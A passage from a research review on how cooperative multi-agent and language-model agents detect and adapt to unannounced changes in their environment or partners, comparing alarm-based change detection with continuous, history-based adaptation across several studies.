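| Ring, ingredients | 439 | 506 (9.3) | 416 (53) | 558 (103) |

Interruptions clearly raised the reward in only two settings, Open with partners that preferred plates (95% confidence interval for the gain: 75 to 601) and Open with partners that preferred ingredients (42 to 566). In every other setting the interval included zero. The alternatives often earned as much or more, so the method's main advantage is that it needs far fewer replans. Frequent replanning did much less harm here than in SyncPlan's kitchen.

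Using the belief to trigger interruptions also seems to raise reward more than showing it to the language model. With the plate-preferring partners in Open, an agent that did neither earned a reward of 1,080. Adding the belief to the prompt raised this to 1,190, while using it only to trigger interruptions raised it to 1,405. Rewards varied widely between runs, with standard deviations above 400.

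The method helped little in Forced Coordination, where each cook can reach only part of the kitchen. Rewards there were between 9 and 18, and the agent interrupted itself less than once per episode. Goel and colleagues attribute this mainly to the language model's weak planning. Their scoring may add to the measured gap, because its fixed list of suitable skills ignores the layout. A cook would count as choosing badly even if it couldn't reach any station where a suitable skill is possible.

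TALENTS and GAMMA are agents trained for this game with reinforcement learning. At least one of them earned more than BayesBeliefAgent in seven of the nine combinations of kitchen and partner group. In the Ring kitchen, with partners that preferred ingredients, TALENTS earned 1,237 and BayesBeliefAgent earned 506.

It is also unclear how so few interruptions could have such a large effect. An episode has 2,400 steps and a skill times out after 30, so the agent makes at least 80 decisions. With the plate-preferring partners in Open, the gap fell from 43% to 17%. This means at least 17 better decisions per episode from an average of two interruptions. A well-timed interruption might set the two cooks on separate tasks for a long time. Comparing the gap shortly before and after each interruption would show whether this happened.

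### Opponents that switch strategy in mid-game

Language models may respond faster when they have no plan to interrupt. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025), models played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against an opponent whose strategy changed partway through. According to the paper's results table, the models took 3.7 rounds to recover after the switch and human players took 5.4. The models received the full history of the game before every move and chose afresh each time, so they had no half-finished skill that could delay their response.

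The comparison with humans is weak. Only ten people took part, and the paper's introduction describes the models as slower to adapt, which contradicts the table. The reported payoffs also look inconsistent with the cooperation rate. A player in this game gets at most 3 per round for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so a model that cooperated in 66.8% of rounds could average at most 3.66, but the table gives 4.01. The two figures might cover different rounds, but the paper doesn't say so.

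### Newer models and continued training

The exact rates in these studies may not hold for newer models. The planted-solution tests used gpt-oss-120b and other models that newer ones have surpassed, and the main BayesBeliefAgent results used GPT-4o. But a newer model doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between belief and action. When Goel and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.2, the gap shrank in three of the six Open and Ring settings and grew in the other three. Raising reasoning effort also has mixed effects. In the AGNI tests on Endless Terminals, going from low to high effort improved GPT-5.4-mini's success on altered tasks from 41.5% to 61.9%, while Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort.

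Some recent models still have difficulty recognising a change. In AdaExploreBench, GPT-6 Sol scored 48% and Gemini-3.8-Flash 64% for accuracy in identifying what had changed.

Agents whose weights are still being trained may behave differently, because falling rewards can change their policy even if they never mention an environment change in their written reasoning. None of these studies kept training an agent while its environment changed, but two of them examined how earlier training affects later adaptation. Singh and colleagues, who built AGNI, trained the small model Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on ordinary Endless Terminals tasks. Its success rose from 36% to 57% on original tasks but only from 7% to 11% on altered ones. When they altered half of the training tasks, the model reached 28–29% on new altered tasks and did about as well as before on original ones. Training it to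 label each action with its purpose, such as inspecting or diagnosing, raised its success on altered tasks to 38%.

Training agents to be curious has been less successful. Engländer and colleagues tried three ways of fine-tuning agents to use unexpected information, but none increased the agents' use of planted solutions. The researchers suggest that agents usually learn from examples in which the environment never contradicts the expert's plan.

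BayesBeliefAgent would also have trouble with a partner that kept learning during an episode. Its prior counts the skills the partner has used earlier in the episode, so it would give weight to skills the partner no longer used. Learning only between episodes would cause little trouble, because the count restarts with each episode.

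## Responding to a change, with and without an alarm

Noticing a change helps only if the agents' response gains them more than it loses. Suppose the two robots suspect that passage A has closed and have 100 rounds left. If it has closed, staying there instead of moving to B loses them 600. If it is still open, leaving loses them 400. With p as their belief that A is closed, they should move together when

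600 · p > 400 · (1 − p), or p > 0.4

In the earlier example of three failures to get through A, the second failure raises the belief from 0.17 to 0.80, past 0.4.

This threshold applies if the robots must make a permanent choice immediately. If they can wait, it is better to try A again after the second failure. Moving to B for good at that point has an expected loss of 0.2 · 400 = 80, while trying A once more and leaving only if they fail again has an expected loss of about 9. They lose 6 if A is closed, and if it is open, there is only a 5% chance that they fail again and leave. After the third failure, leaving at once is slightly better than waiting.

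A similar trade-off determines how sensitive a detector should be. Suppose changes come every N rounds on average, each round of delay loses g, and an unnecessary response loses L. With CUSUM's delay of ln T / D, where T is the average time between false alarms, the loss per round that depends on T is approximately

g · ln T / (D · N) + L / T

This is smallest at T = L · D · N / g. If the response causes ten times the loss, false alarms should be ten times as rare. That adds only about 4.5 rounds to the delay in the earlier passage example.

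### Data, weights and habits

One response is to stop learning from outdated data. MBCD, the single-agent method of Alegre and colleagues, keeps a separate store of real experience for each set of conditions, so an alarm doesn't delete any of it. MBCD also trains on transitions simulated by its own model, and it deletes these after every alarm because simulations of the old conditions would mislead the new policy. Deleting real data is riskier, since a false alarm then destroys data that the agent still needs. Reweighting the data avoids this risk. In the running-robot test by Duan and colleagues, it preserved most of the return by favouring the old transitions that the change had affected least.

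An agent can also reset its optimiser, the procedure that uses errors to update the network's weights. Adam, a widely used optimiser, scales each update by a running average of past squared gradients. This average usually covers roughly the last thousand updates, so it can reflect the old task for a while after a change. Clearing it loses little because the network keeps its weights. A more drastic option is to re-initialise the network's last layers, which erases the agent's action preferences but keeps what the earlier layers have learned about recognising its surroundings. No study seems to have directly tested either reset in a team that meets an unannounced change.

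Restarting from scratch discards everything. Liu and colleagues compared it with the response built into BADA, their behaviour-aware method, and told both when the change happened. After a change, BADA trains the policy to maximise

reward − W(current behaviour, last round's behaviour) + δ · W(current behaviour, behaviour before the change)

where W is the Wasserstein distance. The subtracted distance keeps each update small. The added one rewards the agent for moving away from what it did before the change, and δ is the size of the shift in behaviour at the change point, so a larger change produces a stronger push. BADA recovered faster than the restarted agent. When the researchers varied δ by hand, too strong a push lowered the reward. The method also takes for granted that the old behaviour is wrong, so after a false alarm it would drive the two robots out of a passage that still works.

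### More exploration

Raising the share of random actions lets agents find options they would otherwise avoid because of their old estimates. This works poorly if only one agent does it. If robot 1 explores while robot 2 stays in A, they never meet in B. If both robots choose at random for 20 rounds, they try each of the four joint choices about five times.

*Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration* (2024) presents PACE, an agent trained to explore so that it can find out what kind of partner it has. It bases its actions on a record of recent episodes, called its context. In one test in a cooking game, the partners changed without notice after five of ten episodes. PACE monitored its rewards for signs of a switch, and when it detected one, it cleared its context and started exploring again. It succeeded 43.5% of the time, compared with 55.3% when the partners stayed the same.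 Two agents without such a detector succeeded about 12% of the time, but their policies barely responded to partners at all. Running PACE with its detector switched off would show how much the detector adds. Without the reward that encourages exploration, PACE's success with unchanging partners fell from 55.3% to 17.3%.

### Stored and new policies

After an alarm, MBCD switches to the policy it stored for the best-fitting known conditions. If none fits, it creates a new model with an empty data store. The new policy starts as a copy of the previous one, which saves time if the old and new conditions have something in common.

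Alegre and colleagues compared MBCD on the simulated running robot with MBPO, a similar learning method with one model, one policy and no alarm. When the robot first met a joint fault, wind or a new target speed, the two methods did about equally well. When similar conditions returned later in the run, MBCD was soon close to optimal, while MBPO did worse because it had averaged over all the conditions and forgotten what it had learned. So the alarm helped little on its own, but it was useful for choosing which stored model and policy to reuse.

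Agents in a team must retrieve matching policies. If robot 1 retrieves the policy for "A closed" and robot 2 retrieves the one for "A open", they receive no reward, and without a shared signal they may not detect the mismatch.

When the change is small, an agent may be able to calculate a better starting point than a copy. *Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity* (2026) describes another agent's behaviour by a parameter κ, and the learner's policy by parameters θ. At a local optimum, a small change in θ doesn't alter the return. This condition makes it possible to work out S, the rate at which the best θ shifts as κ changes. The learner then starts from

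θ_start = θ_old + S · (κ_new − κ_old)

Suppose a car follows another at a distance of 30 metres and, according to S, the best distance grows by 1.5 metres for each extra km/h. If the car in front speeds up by 2 km/h, the learner starts from 33 metres and fine-tunes from there. This works only if the learner knows or can identify both values of κ, and if the best policy changes smoothly. The robots' best choice switches abruptly between passages, so a gradual correction would not help them.

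### Recovering from a teammate's malfunction

When a teammate breaks down, the others may have to help it or do its work. Findik, Hasenfus and Azadeh (2024), in *Collaborative Adaptation for Recovery from Unforeseen Malfunctions*, speed this up by changing whose rewards count. Their team reward is

r_team = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · rⱼ

where the weight wᵢⱼ sets how much agent j's reward counts for agent i.

In their grid world, four agents each earn 10 for reaching a resource and lose 1 per step for every resource still uncollected, unless they are on a resource location. An agent can push a neighbour that isn't moving. After 5,000 episodes, the researchers immobilised the green agent and made all the agents explore more. One version also received new weights that prioritised the green agent's reward. The table shows total rewards over ten runs with 95% confidence intervals. In the first row, each agent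 learns independently. VDN adds up the agents' value estimates.

| Method | Before the fault | After the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learners | 24.0 ± 0.0 | −1.0 ± 22.6 |
| VDN | 22.2 ± 1.6 | −240.0 ± 72.9 |
| VDN with new weights | 22.2 ± 2.4 | 37.0 ± 1.5 |

With the new weights, one agent pushed the green agent down a cell and another pushed it sideways to the nearest resource. Extra exploration alone wasn't enough. In 60% of the runs with plain VDN, the agents got stuck pushing one another or collected resources without helping.

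However, the reweighted team earned more reward with a broken member than the original team did when healthy. A healthy green agent could have stood still and let the others push it, so the team's original solution was not the best available. Part of the gain may therefore come from better weights rather than recovery. Testing the same weights on a healthy team would separate the two effects.

A second test used a simulated ant with a separate agent for each leg. When one leg stopped working, the researchers did the opposite and set the other legs' weight on it to zero, because its value estimates had become unreliable. After the fault and further training, the reweighted team's reward rose by 44, but so did the reward of MADDPG, which got no new weights. Distance travelled supports reweighting more clearly. The reweighted ant kept 97% of its earlier distance and the MADDPG ant kept 82%,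 although each figure comes from only three runs.

The weights, which people chose, thus moved in opposite directions in the two tasks. Findik and colleagues also assume a detector that reports when the fault occurred and which agent has it. The experiments therefore show how a team can perform with a correct diagnosis, but not with a late or mistaken one.

### Adapting without an alarm

An alarm requires a yes-or-no decision that an agent may not need to make. A policy that takes recent history as input can adjust its actions a little after every observation. If its training includes many changes, it learns how much evidence to wait for as it learns to maximise the return, because responding too early or too late lowers that return. Nobody has to choose a threshold or estimate how often changes occur. Such a policy can follow a partner that drifts without any change point, and an unlucky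 run of rewards doesn't reset its memory. Training can also help agents coordinate. If A closes at a random round in many training episodes and both robots see the same failures, they can learn to leave after the same number of failures.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Teammate Adaptation in the Presence of Sudden Policy Change*, apply this idea to teammates that they don't control and that may change policy within an episode. During training, their method, Fastap, sorts teammates' behaviour into groups without fixing the number of groups beforehand. It uses the Chinese restaurant process, in which a new item joins an existing group with a probability proportional to the group's size, or starts a new group. If one group has eight items, another has two and a new group has a weight of 1, the probabilities are 8/11, 2/11 and 1/11. Common kinds of teammate therefore attract most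 new examples, but a new kind can always be added. During execution, each agent infers the current situation using only its local information. Zhang and colleagues report better results than several other methods, both with stable teammates and with ones that change.

A library of teammates or responses is limited to what somebody put into it. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) therefore generates a policy on the spot. The agent retrieves records of how teammates and opponents behaved, and a hypernetwork turns these into the weights of the policy network. The paper reports improvements with unfamiliar partners and opponents in three sets of games. However, the hypernetwork learned from a limited pool of policies, so the agent can still meet behaviour that it has no good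 response to.

*Adapt to Environment Sudden Changes by Learning a Context Sensitive Policy* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports that earlier single-agent, history-based policies were slow and unstable at inferring the new situation after a sudden change, when they need to be fast. So a policy without an alarm can also have a detection delay, even though it doesn't report one.

The evidence with partners is mixed. *CooT* (2025) tested an agent that adapts to a new partner by reading their earlier episodes together, without changing its weights. Across five kitchens, the agent improved over the first 15 episodes and then levelled off, while PACE improved only marginally. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) found only a small average gain in mean return between the first 20 episodes with a partner and the last 20, for every method tested.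 The paper interprets this as weak adaptation, but the comparison would miss an agent that adapted within its first episode.

Accumulated beliefs can also worsen an agent's response to a change. In *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), agents keep a profile of a partner's traits, such as cooperativeness or competence, but the profile has no mechanism for detecting a change. The partner's traits flip after 25 of 50 rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the profile remained useful overall. In the stag hunt, where the highest reward requires both players to choose the risky option, agents with a profile made worse choices after the flip than agents without one.

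### Learning at different speeds

When all the agents keep learning, their simultaneous adjustments can prevent them from coordinating. Suppose robot 1 is in A and robot 2 is in B, and each moves to where the other was in the last round. They keep swapping places and never meet, but they would meet immediately if only one of them moved.

*Dealing With Non-stationarity in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which three agents estimate an unknown number. Each agent sees the number with some noise and multiplies what it sees by a weight, and the team reports the average of the three results. If the weights start at 0 and all three agents repeatedly choose their best weight at the same time, the weights go to 2, then −0.67, then 2.89, then −1.85. The swings keep growing because each agent corrects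 the whole team's error as if the other two would keep their weights fixed. If the agents take turns, the weights settle at 0.86.

Taking turns always leads to a point where no agent can do better by changing alone, but that point may not be the best one. For example, if A reopens while both robots use B, they will never leave B by taking turns.

Strict turns are also slow, because only one agent learns at a time. Nekoei and colleagues let one agent learn fast while the others learn slowly, and rotate the roles on a fixed schedule. Across 12 cooperative tasks scored from 0 to 1, the average rose from 0.534 to 0.599 for teams using PPO and from 0.363 to 0.404 for teams using Q-learning. The new Q-learning version has three settings to tune instead of one, which gives it more chances to find a good combination. With 50 trials each, it still did better than plain Q-learning in 7 of 10 tasks.

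The method reduces the disturbance that ordinary learning causes, so a detector would also have less to mistake for a change in the environment. It is unclear whether the method helps after an abrupt change, because the study didn't include one. The earlier pair of Q-learners gives reason for doubt, because the fast robot lost its good estimate for B while it waited for the slow one. Rotating the roles might prevent this, but the agents have to agree on the schedule in advance, and a change may occur while the agent best placed to notice it is the slow one.

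### Training for varied conditions

Another way to do without an alarm is to train the team under many conditions. Kim and colleagues combined 63 opponent strategies with three starting distances to make 189 configurations of their simulated battles. They trained teams on some configurations and tested them on others.

LEICA adds a bonus for actions that steer the opponent. It separates the parts of the state that the team changes directly, such as its soldiers' positions, from those that mainly depend on the opponent, and trains neural networks to predict both. It uses these predictions to estimate how strongly each directly changeable part affects the opponent's next response. It then gives each of these parts a weight that combines this estimate with the part's effect on the team's expected return. An action earns a bonus if it changes the heavily weighted parts more than the agent's average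 action would.

| Method | Win rate, familiar configurations | Win rate, unfamiliar configurations |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 61.0% | 34.5% |
| MAPPO that infers the configuration from history | 64.4% | 40.1% |
| M3PPO, trained against worst-case disturbances | 40.1% | 15.3% |
| LEICA | 78.2% | 59.5% |

When a further test removed the bonus but kept the inference, the win rate against unfamiliar configurations in the medium-sized set fell from 56.5% to 28.1%, not far above MAPPO's 19.7%. Preparing for the worst case also did badly, perhaps because a team that expects constant sabotage learns to play too cautiously.

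LEICA's teams still had a win rate almost 19 percentage points lower against unfamiliar configurations, and in the largest set they won only 33.9% of those battles. They also never faced a switch during a battle. LEICA fixes its division of the state after the first tenth of training, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this division may need updating if the environment itself changes.

### Choosing a response without identifying the opponent

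Even an agent with a library of responses can choose one without deciding which opponent it faces. Suppose it assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to three possible opponents. The best response to the most likely opponent earns 10 against that opponent and 0 against the others, for an average of 4. A response that earns 6 against all three is better, although it isn't the best response to any of them.

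Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games*, compared ways of choosing among policies in a game where two pursuers try to catch an evader among obstacles. They trained nine pursuer policies, each to catch a different evader, and a selector chose one of these policies at every step. Some selectors were classifiers that estimated which evader they faced and used the matching policy. Another learned which policy to use from capture rewards alone. This reward-trained selector earned 11.2% more than the best classifier and 19.8% more than a classifier trained only on recorded games. Late in a game, it picked the matching policy no more often than random choice would.

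One reason is that each policy learned to play from the start of a game. Other policies may move the pursuers into positions where the matching policy has had little practice. To test this, the researchers revealed the evader's identity after a delay and used the matching policy from then on. The return fell quickly as the delay grew, and with long delays it was below that of the reward-trained selector. The comparison at long delays is weaker evidence than it looks, because if the delay is long enough, the true identity arrives too late to matter and the choice of policy is left to the classifier, which the reward-trained selector already beats.

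The result is still relevant to alarms because a detector that correctly identifies the new situation after 20 steps may trigger a response that would have been right at step 0 but no longer is. However, the evader never changed within a game and was always one of the nine the selector had trained against.

### Where the two approaches part

Agents with and without an alarm differ most when a change falls outside the range of their training. Alegre and colleagues compared MBCD with GrBAL and ReBAL, two methods that train on varied conditions and then adjust their models continuously. In a maze whose walls and targets moved, MBCD did better even under familiar conditions. When conditions appeared that were unlike any in training, it recovered after a short dip, while the other two did poorly. An agent without an alarm cannot tell that nothing it has learned applies. If the robots had trained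 with closures of A but never of B, they would respond to failure by going to B, even when B was the passage that had closed. Mirsky and colleagues describe a similar weakness in agents that update beliefs over known types of teammate. If such an agent gives a type zero probability, it may never recognise a switch to that type, and a separate change detector can help. After recognising the change, the agent still has to learn a new policy while its reward is low.

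False alarms weaken the case for using a detector. In one of the shooting scenarios that Liu and colleagues used, only the look of the medical kits changed, and learners without a detector regained fairly high rewards after several updates. CRL-Unsup, a rival to BADA that compares long-term and short-term rewards, seemed to raise false alarms there, and its unnecessary adaptations made learning less stable. PPR, the detector for multi-agent returns, raised a false alarm about every 1,870 episodes before the target moved. If each alarm led to a reset that took 500 episodes to recover from, the team would spend more than a quarter of its time relearning unnecessarily. A false alarm does less damage if the agent responds by switching to a stored policy, since it can switch back.

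When changes recur, the advantage of an alarm depends on how an agent without one uses its experience. MBCD beat learners that kept overwriting a single policy. A policy with fixed weights that takes recent history as input doesn't overwrite what it learned. It can recognise a returning partner without a library, as long as that partner resembles one from training.

No study seems to have taken one trained team, changed its environment without notice, and compared a response triggered by an alarm with continuous adaptation. The direct comparisons by Alegre and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues used single agents. PACE was tested with changing partners, but it was compared with agents that hardly adapted.

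An alarm also leaves a record of its time, statistic and threshold, which an operator can check against the repair log for passage A. A history-based policy changes its behaviour through numbers inside a network, so nobody may notice until the results suffer. Logging its choices may not help, because those of Kalanther and colleagues' best selector revealed little about which evader it faced. But a team could adapt continuously while a detector such as PPR keeps a log for operators without controlling the response. A false alarm would then take up some of an operator's time without affecting the robots.
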